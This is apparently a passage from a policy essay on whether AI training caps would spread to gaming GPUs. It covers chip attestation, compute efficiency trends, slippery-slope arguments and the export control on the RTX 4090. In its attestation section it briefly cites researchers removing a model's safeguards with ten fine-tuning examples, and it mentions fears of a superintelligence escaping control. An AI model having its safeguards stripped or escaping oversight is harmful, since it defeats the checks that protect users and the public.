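Nvidia's failure doesn't show that every lock will fail, because its lock had no legal backing and miners could make money immediately by breaking it. Microsoft's Xbox One console, released in 2013, resisted hackers for about a decade. But consoles are secure partly because they run only approved programs. If a personal computer did the same, its owner would need permission to run a program they had written. A limit that targets only one kind of work leaves owners more freedom but seems easier to defeat.

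### Can a chip be good at games and bad at AI?

A manufacturer could leave something out of its chips that AI needs and games don't, instead of detecting AI work. Sceptics point out that graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying and adding tables of numbers. A game uses this arithmetic to rotate and light objects on the screen, and a model uses it to process words or images. Any chip that can do one can in principle do the other.

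The chips differ in speed, memory and how quickly they can exchange data. Nvidia's published specifications for the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, and the H100 allow a comparison:

| | RTX 4090 | H100 | Advantage of the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic for training (trillion operations per second) | 165 | 989 | 6 times |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 24 | 80 | 3.3 times |
| Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | 1,008 | 3,350 | 3.3 times |
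| Fastest link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 64 | 900 | 14 times |

Nvidia's 4090 gaming card cost about $1,600 at launch and gave roughly four times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 at $40,000. Large developers still choose H100s, mainly for their memory and the fast links between them. Nvidia's software licence also forbids using its gaming cards in data centres.

Nvidia already makes its gaming cards worse at training than they need to be. The 4090 does the matrix arithmetic common in training at half speed when it adds up the results in the precise 32-bit format. A more expensive workstation card, built around the same chip design, does this at full speed. So manufacturers can slow training by at least a factor of two without ruining games. But if the price of chip performance falls by 30% a year, as Alexander expects, the same money would buy twice the performance in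 about two years, which would cancel out that slowdown.

Slowing the links between gaming cards would probably work better than slowing the cards themselves. A card could then be fast by itself but poorly suited to a large cluster. Most games run on one card, and Nvidia removed the high-speed connector between cards from the 4090 without much harm to players. But the limit would also have to cover the card's ordinary connection to the computer, which games need to load data.

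Stopping a single card from running a model is much harder. To produce each word fragment, a card typically has to read all the weights the model uses. If those weights fill 20 gigabytes, the 4090's memory is fast enough for at most about 50 fragments a second. Limiting it to five a second would require memory a tenth as fast, which would also severely slow modern games. Many games use small neural networks to sharpen the picture, so removing the circuits that run these networks would make those games worse too.

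Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Engineers can probably make a good gaming chip that is bad at joining a frontier training run, but they can't easily make one that is bad at running or slightly modifying an existing model. Redesigned consumer chips, which Plan A holds in reserve, could help enforce a training cap but would do little to enforce a distribution limit.

### Attestation for open models

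Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes letting people download open-weight models and putting the controls in the chips that run them. The chips would use attestation, in which hardware signs a report about what it is running. He argues that restricting downloads without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and unmonitored copies.

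Every training run above a set amount of compute would produce a signed record of the compute and chips used. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on attested hardware, which would prevent unauthorised duplication. Chips would also have to report their compliance periodically, and those that missed a deadline would lose some capabilities but keep working. Computers without a constant connection could store a licence that expires unless somebody renews it.

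The rule on registered copies seems to restrict deployment, although Gomes thinks these rules would not restrict what people train or how they deploy it. If each copy needs approved hardware, people could download a leading model's weights but couldn't freely run or share them, so the model would no longer be open in the usual sense.

His rules also don't cover some of the risks he describes. He cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with only ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A job that small would never reach a threshold for large training runs. He also notes that people can run compressed models on consumer hardware, but his plan for replacing old equipment concentrates on data-centre chips. To record small changes made at home, the rules would need to set a far lower threshold and cover gaming cards.

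Gomes accepts that old chips would stay outside the scheme for years, and compares this with the gradual phase-outs of leaded gasoline and ozone-destroying chemicals. The comparison works for training that needs the newest chips, but it is weaker for dangerous models that already run on old chips, because their owners have no reason to upgrade.

He cites warnings that governments could use such chips to shut down inconvenient activity, and proposes four safeguards against this kind of repression. Several parties would have to agree before anyone could slow a chip, revoke its licence or restrict where it works. A tamper-evident log, open to independent audit, would record every licence, check and penalty. The rules would expire unless the authorities renewed them. Civil-society groups would have seats in the oversight body, access to the logs and the right to challenge decisions.

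Shared control would make it difficult for one government to switch off another's computers. It would protect people less if all the governments involved wanted the same power over their own citizens. In a data centre, the log would record a company's operations. If the scheme reached homes, the log might also show when people trained or ran models on their own computers, and auditors would have to protect it from the officials whose decisions it recorded.

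Attestation also requires users to rely on the chip manufacturer's assurances and on the independence of whoever checks the chip's reports. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) argues that attestation therefore moves the need for trust rather than removing it. A large cloud company can hire experts to test the manufacturer's assurances, but someone who buys a laptop has to accept them untested.

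### A factory rule that works inside the home

A handful of companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, design nearly all the graphics hardware in personal computers. Inspectors could enforce a rule on consumer chips by testing samples from these companies, without entering anyone's home. The rule would regulate as few companies as a rule on H100s, but it would operate in hundreds of millions of homes for as long as people kept their computers.

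The claim that invasiveness depends on where enforcement happens assumes that a rule affects people at the place where officials impose it. With locked hardware, officials impose the rule at the factory, but it also restricts what owners can do with their computers. A fair measure of invasiveness has to include the effects on both manufacturers and owners.

How much surveillance a chip involves also depends on whether it reports what it records. Many colour copiers refuse to copy banknotes, which restricts their owners slightly and reveals nothing about them. Many colour laser printers add tiny yellow dots to each page that encode the printer's serial number, so investigators can trace a document to the machine that printed it. Manufacturers built in both features without visiting any customers. A chip with slow links is like the copier in that it restricts its owner without revealing anything,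 while a chip that must report on its work to keep its licence is closer to the printer, and an update could make it report new things.

### How invasive is each method?

| | Possession offence | Scanning on the device | Locked hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lives under it | Everyone who might hold the file, though police examine only suspects | Everyone whose device has the scanner | A few chip designers and everyone who buys their chips |
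| What others can see | Potentially everything on a seized device | Matches, or nothing if the scanner only blocks | Nothing with a fixed limit; software and usage with attestation |
| How often it checks | When police have a lead | Whenever the owner saves or opens a file | Never with a fixed limit; at every report with attestation |
| What force backs it | Arrest and prison | Blocked files or a report to the authorities | A slower chip or the loss of some functions |

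A possession offence is the most intrusive option for the few people whom police investigate, but it affects the rest of the public least. It affects the public more if police start using download records or scanners to catch more offenders.

Scanning examines less of each person's life but covers the whole population. Checking only for a short list of exact hashes, without reporting matches to the police, would be fairly mild. A scanner that tests behaviour or reads a computer's memory would have much more access, and the owner would depend on whoever controls the scanner's updates.

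Locked hardware can work without access to personal information, and its penalty is usually mild. But the chip applies that penalty immediately, without a warrant or a hearing. Someone accused of possessing a banned file can tell a court that he is a researcher or didn't know what the file was. If a chip wrongly slows down its owner's work, she has no comparable defence unless the law requires someone to answer her complaint and gives that person the power to lift the limit.

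## Whether enforcement would move down to consumer GPUs

A government that regulates only chip factories, data centres and model hubs may sincerely intend to leave personal computers alone, but it might change its mind if people could do at home what the rules forbid elsewhere. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh (2003) explained in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* how voters can end up with a harshly enforced law that they would have rejected at the start, because a milder version came first.

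### How a weak rule creates demand for a stronger one

Volokh's example, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022) reprints, is a ban on marijuana. Voters can keep the drug legal, ban it but enforce the ban lightly, or ban it and enforce the ban with intrusive searches and strict penalties. Any change needs 55% of the vote, and the voters divide as follows:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
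|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Lenient ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strict ban | Lenient ban |
| 20% | Lenient ban | Legal | Strict ban |
| 10% | Lenient ban | Strict ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strict ban | Legal | Lenient ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Lenient ban | Legal |

A strict ban can't pass directly, because only 50% of voters prefer it to legality. A lenient ban passes with 60%. Once the lenient ban is law, 60% would rather have a strict one, so that passes too, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The 50% who want to return to legality are too few to repeal it. The outcome depends on the 20% who would rather have no ban but prefer a strict ban to one that people ignore. Volokh mentions former president William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition because he thought it difficult or impossible to enforce, then supported warrantless wiretaps to enforce it.

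Volokh also suggests why attitudes may harden. A ban drives out the most law-abiding people first, and the people who remain get less sympathy. Politicians who don't want to admit that a law has failed can say it only needs a little more enforcement. Both could happen with AI. If a government restricted training AI models at home, students and hobbyists would probably stop, and the public might come to associate home training with criminals.

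This process could extend an AI rule to gaming cards only if home computers can do what the rule aims to prevent, and enough people do it for voters or officials to notice. A harsher rule must also look likely to work, and no legal barrier can be strong enough to stop the government from adopting it.

A training cap also differs from a marijuana ban in that it can fail even if everybody obeys it. As training becomes more efficient, somebody may eventually be able to train a dangerous model without exceeding the cap. Voters would have no lawbreakers to resent, but a government that feared the model would have a more urgent reason to tighten the rule.

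### How fast training gets cheaper

The most widely used estimate of this trend comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a 2.7-fold improvement each year, which researchers often round to threefold. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, close to the range of 2 to 6 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of about sixfold for modern models.

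MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a much faster improvement, of 16-fold to 60-fold each year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how little computing power later developers need to match an existing capability. It also includes post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, whereas Ho and colleagues concentrated on the main run. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the method but agreed that threefold was too low for catching up.

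All of these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates the improvement at several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It adds that most of the gain may come from better training data, not better algorithms.

A simple illustration shows what these rates could mean for home computers. Suppose a gaming card performs 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, slightly more than an RTX 4090, and training uses 40% of that speed. The card can then do about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. A capability that costs 10²⁶ FLOP today is 40,000 times out of its reach. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the card's owner has to wait

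years = log(40,000) / log(g).

The table also includes an owner who always has the newest card at the same price. For this owner, it assumes that compute per dollar grows 1.5 times each year, as *From AGI to ASI* reports. The last column covers someone with 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside a monitored facility.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | One gaming card | One card, always the newest | 16 H100s |
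|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9.6 years | 7.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 6-fold | 5.9 years | 4.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 16-fold | 3.8 years | 3.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 2.6 years | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |

Small clusters would threaten the cap well before gaming cards did. At a threefold gain, someone with 16 H100s could reach the capability about four years before someone with a single gaming card. A government trying to preserve its cap would therefore probably inspect start-ups and university server rooms before private homes.

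Whether enforcement would move down to consumer GPUs also depends on how high the limit is. Matching Grok 4's training run would take about 200,000 of these cards running for a year. Reaching MIRI's prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year would take 400, and reaching its monitoring threshold of 10²² would take four. An enthusiast could own four cards today, so a limit that low would raise the problem of consumer hardware from the first day.

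### Do the gains reach small computers?

The illustration assumes that an improvement found in large training runs helps equally in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed modern components from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. The components they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other improvements in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold, so the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold.

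Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the move from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, which nearly all developers now use. Transformers were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of training data, which matters more in large runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

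A 100-fold gain over 11 years is only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the gaming card in the illustration would need 25 years. That is probably an overestimate, because the experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, and a card running for a year could train a much larger one. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate from these small models to large ones, and their study covers progress only up to 2023 and leaves out post-training. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that home training will become as powerful as the faster estimates imply.

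Memory also limits training on consumer GPUs. Ordinary training methods need roughly 16 bytes for each weight, so a card with 24 gigabytes can train a model of up to about 1.5 billion weights. Developers can save memory by using less precise numbers or moving some data to the rest of the computer, but this usually slows training or reduces accuracy. Anyone training a dangerous model on one card would have to fit its abilities into a very small fraction of the weights that frontier models use today.

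A training cap might shift research toward methods that make the cap obsolete. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms increase capability only while developers keep adding compute, so progress would eventually stop if they stopped adding it. But developers may have discovered methods that favour large runs because they were building larger clusters. Under a lasting cap, they would have more reason to look for ways to improve small runs, as some university laboratories already do.

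Such research may be difficult without large clusters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a University of Chicago team, found that the biggest algorithmic advances of the past needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Followers may also catch up more slowly once the leaders stop, because they often distil the leaders' models, and a cap that prevented new frontier models would leave them with nothing stronger to copy. The 16-fold to 60-fold rates are therefore poor guides to the pace of progress under a working cap.

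Efficiency gains also take time to spread. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that shared improvements made training 7.5 times as efficient over the period it studied, while some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. A hobbyist can't use a method that a company keeps secret, but Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms. If efficiency triples each year, a 61-fold advantage equals 3.7 years of progress, so publication could bring powerful home training years closer. Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic research, which would delay powerful home training.

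A single consumer GPU seems more likely to take ten years or more than four to match today's largest training runs. A temporary cap could therefore end well before enforcement had to reach consumer GPUs, but a cap that governments want to keep at the same level for several decades would probably have to cover them eventually.

### Linking many small computers

Someone unwilling to wait could join many computers together. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, using data-centre chips on three continents. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest run Alexander counts is at 0.1% of frontier scale, which would be about eight times as large as INTELLECT-1's if Grok 4 represents the frontier. Newer methods can cut the communication between chips by a factor of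 a thousand or more, so distance matters much less.

Both runs used data-centre chips, which have far more memory than gaming cards and usually much faster internet connections, so neither shows that home computers could do the same.

Plan A estimates that a frontier run would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which is hundreds of millions of average devices. But anyone seriously trying to evade a cap would choose fast gaming cards, and the calculation above requires only 200,000 of them. Most of the difference probably comes from weak phones, slow home connections and the work lost in coordinating so many devices, none of which the calculation includes. Plan A may also assume a larger training run.

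At the RTX 4090's launch price, 200,000 cards would cost $320 million, and at 450 watts each they would draw 90 megawatts. A company that put them in one building would have a data centre, which inspectors could find the same way they find others. Sellers could report very large orders of gaming cards without recording the names of people who buy just one.

If the cards stayed in people's homes, the organiser would have to recruit the owners or hijack their machines. A public appeal to 200,000 gamers would be easy to notice. Hijacking computers is already a crime, and authorities can investigate it by looking for the organiser. Decentralised training is therefore a weaker reason for inspecting homes than it appears, at least while a dangerous run needs many thousands of cards.

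### How soon the best models run at home

Limits on distributing models become harder to enforce sooner than limits on training them, because running a model takes much less compute than training it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming card could run models that matched the best models from about a year earlier or less. The comparison relies on benchmark scores, which may overstate the abilities of small models whose developers prepared them for similar tests. Small models can also store less factual knowledge.

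Prices suggest a somewhat slower change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that better algorithms cut the price of running open-weight models by 3.2-fold a year at a fixed score on difficult science questions, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The compressed weights of Kimi K3 take up 1,400 gigabytes, 58 times the memory of an RTX 4090. If memory needs fell as fast as prices, a model as capable as Kimi K3 would fit on that card in about three and a half years, with a range of two to nine years. This is only a rough check on Epoch AI's figure, because memory needs may not fall at the same rate as prices.

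A government that wanted to keep a new frontier capability off home computers might have between one and a few years to act. The first open-weight models to match that capability would probably be too large to run on a gaming card, but smaller ones would follow.

This schedule assumes that companies keep publishing new weights. If every large developer obeyed a ban on publishing them, home users would have to rely on old models, stolen copies and whatever small developers could train. Better models would reach them more slowly, even without controls on consumer GPUs. One uncooperative country with a capable developer could undo this by letting it publish weights. A government that still wanted to keep those models from its citizens would then have to monitor downloads or give up.

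### Lowering the cap, restricting research or redesigning chips

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, proposed in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments cap the compute used for training and lower the cap as algorithms improved. *The Closing Window* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about thresholds, but warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

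A falling cap reaches small users quickly. If it started at 10²⁶ FLOP and fell threefold each year, it would pass 10²⁴ after about four years and 10²² after a little more than eight. By then it would cover the owner of four gaming cards. A government could announce this schedule in advance so that voters would know what they were accepting, but the rule would still eventually apply to computers in people's homes.

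MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, is meant to prevent this by slowing efficiency improvements. It would ban research on AI algorithms that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues describe the bans as narrow and would enforce them through law and several kinds of verification. If efficiency stopped improving, a fixed cap could remain useful for decades, and gaming cards would stay too weak to matter.

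Restricting research would require inspectors to watch researchers as well as chips. Somebody would have to decide which ideas are dangerous and find out who is working on them. Researchers can test some ideas on an ordinary computer, or write them down without using one. Such a rule could be more intrusive than a licence for gaming cards, even though it would affect fewer people. The evidence that major advances needed large clusters strengthens MIRI's case, because controlling the clusters would prevent some forbidden research without anyone reading scientists' notes.

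Aaron Scher of MIRI, discussing the group's treaty proposals, conceded that H100s are probably less than ten times better than top gaming cards. He expected the treaty to control some desktop machines marketed for AI, which are often within a factor of three of data-centre chips. He thought banning the very best consumer GPUs would be "not so bad", but banning ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible. The proposal leaves the definition of an AI chip to a technical body, which could extend the rule to more consumer hardware, perhaps with little public debate.

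Under Plan A, governments might act on consumer hardware if production was on course to reach about twice its current level, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. They could issue manufacturers a limited number of tradable permits to make chips (cap-and-trade), require designs that can't train AI, or combine the two by limiting ordinary chips while allowing unlimited redesigned ones. Alexander says buyers would pay a higher price but wouldn't need a licence. He expects production to reach the trigger in the mid-2030s unless there is an economic boom.

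Permits could be expensive. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the plan's prediction that permits for robots, which it would limit in a similar way, would cost around $200,000 each. Nothing suggests that a laptop permit would cost nearly that much, but the example shows how expensive permits can become when demand far exceeds the cap.

Plan A's trigger also leaves out the efficiency of training, because it counts only devices. If efficiency tripled each year, the share of today's devices needed to match today's frontier would fall from 5–10% to about 0.1% in four years, a much bigger change than a doubling of production. Efficiency gains matter less under Plan A than they would under a fixed cap, because the plan lets companies train steadily better models from the early 2030s, and home computers would threaten the agreement only if they caught up with this rising limit. But the plan holds the limit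 still in the mid-2030s, when Alexander expects consumer production to double, so the danger would be greatest then.

### The argument that lasting limits lead to a police state

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) argues that no pause can last for decades without severe repression. He uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power to suggest that developers could eventually train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million when he wrote. The trained model might run on a consumer device, since a brain needs only 12 watts.

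Barnett thinks restricting hardware would work only for a limited time. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that raised it by 1,000% might lose its effect within a decade. Better algorithms would be even harder to stop, since he believes they come mostly from small projects and published ideas. Stopping them would require global monitoring and policing to suppress what people ordinarily consider free speech. Each country would also be tempted to defect and get rich, as tax havens do when they undermine agreements on taxing capital.

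In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise argue that as AI gets cheaper to build, keeping it out of people's hands requires harsher measures. They would rather make society resilient to the misuse of AI.

Parts of Barnett's argument look weaker now. His estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP could be wrong by several orders of magnitude because it depends on comparing a brain with a computer. The later research on scale also suggests that small projects contribute less than he assumed. But consumer hardware only has to catch up once, and it has unlimited time to do so if the rule is meant to last indefinitely. Barnett admits his conclusion is uncertain, and agrees that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe.

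His argument is much weaker against a temporary cap. A government that plans to lift its cap in ten years may do so before any gaming card can train the models it fears, but it has to show that it really would lift the cap.

### When a gaming card came under export control

The United States has already extended one AI rule to a consumer GPU. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its export limits to cover chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scores about 5,300, roughly a third of an H100's score, so exporters needed clearance to send the card to China.

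Nvidia then designed a version for China, the RTX 4090D, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a score just below the limit. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, she was "going to control it the very next day", according to Zero Shot Press' *The Geopolitical Chessboard*. The 4090D still went on sale. Meanwhile, the technology press reported that Chinese workshops were stripping ordinary 4090s and rebuilding them for AI servers.

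The limit didn't require people who owned the card to register it, report what they ran or install monitoring software, and gamers in the United States could still buy one. The government had extended the rule to a consumer product but still enforced it against manufacturers and exporters. Enforcement creep therefore has two parts, which critics often treat as one. A rule may cover weaker hardware, and officials may begin to check the people who own it.

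A domestic training cap might not allow the same separation. An export limit can work at the border because it aims to keep chips out of particular countries. To stop dangerous training everywhere, including at home, the government would have to restrict sales to its own citizens. It could do that at the factory, by allowing only weaker cards, or in the shop, by checking buyers and limiting how many cards each could buy. Shop checks would resemble the logbooks for cold medicine. Neither method would affect powerful cards people already owned.

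### Rules that could stop the slide

Volokh advises people considering a mild law to ask, before they vote, which harsher law its enforcement problems would make popular, how likely and harmful that law would be, and whether an assurance given at the start could prevent it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* adds that fear of the harsher law can defeat a mild one that would have been best for society. In the marijuana example, the 20% who want a lenient ban but hate a strict one might vote against both, reducing support for the lenient ban from 60% to 40%. Supporters of a data-centre cap therefore have their own reason to offer a convincing promise about home computers.

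The most obvious promise is to exempt home computers. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, wanted the rules to cover only hardware too powerful to run at home, and objected to any fixed benchmark that technology would overtake. The reader suggested exempting any hardware that could run from a normal 120-volt outlet. A typical American outlet supplies up to 1,800 watts, enough for a computer with three RTX 4090s. As chips did more work per watt, the exemption would cover more computing power.

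An exemption that stopped at a certain number of FLOP per second would do the opposite. It would seem generous at first but cover fewer new computers each year. The outlet rule protects people better, but it also guarantees that the cap will weaken. Legislators who adopt it have to accept that some people may one day train models at home that companies are forbidden to train in data centres. If they won't accept that, they are likely to remove the exemption when it first matters.

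An ordinary law can't bind the legislature that passed it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk* therefore discusses constitutions as a way to prevent a lenient ban from leading to a strict one. In Volokh's example, the move from the lenient ban to the strict one wins 60% of the vote. If the constitution required a two-thirds vote for home enforcement, the same voters would keep the lenient ban. The American constitution already limits searches of homes, but it gives much less protection against restrictions on what Nvidia may sell.

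An expiry date can limit how long harsh enforcement lasts, but it can't prevent it from starting. Suppose the strict ban in Volokh's example lapsed after five years unless 55% voted to renew it. Only 50% prefer it to legality, so it would end, whereas without an expiry date that 50% would be enough to keep it. The lenient ban would win renewal with 60%, though, and could become strict again during its next term.

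Governments also tend to renew emergency measures. Barnett points to Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, which became a complete phase-out. He also lists moratoria that ended fairly quickly, including scientists' voluntary pause on recombinant DNA research in 1974. He expects an AI pause to last, as Germany's did, because nobody may be able to prove that a new system is safe. If the law required that proof from developers before the pause could end, it might never end. A law that expired on a fixed date unless officials showed a continuing danger would put the burden of proof on the officials instead.

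Defending against misuse reduces the need for either kind of promise. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, software companies can use AI to find and fix weaknesses before criminals find them, and banks can improve their fraud checks. These defences work against anyone who attempts the crime, whichever model they use and wherever they run it. Faster gaming cards don't weaken them, though they may make attackers more skilled. Some defences involve surveillance, since a DNA supplier has to know its customers, but the surveillance covers a few dangerous purchases rather than the computers of everyone who might make one.

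MIRI would answer that no such defence can stop a superintelligence that escapes human control. If that is right, governments can't rely on resilience and have to prevent the training, perhaps for decades. For fraud, cyberattacks and many biological threats, a cap or release rule could allow a few years to build defences and then expire. The home exemption would be much more likely to survive in those cases, because by the time gaming cards became powerful enough to matter, the government would have less reason to fear what people did with them.
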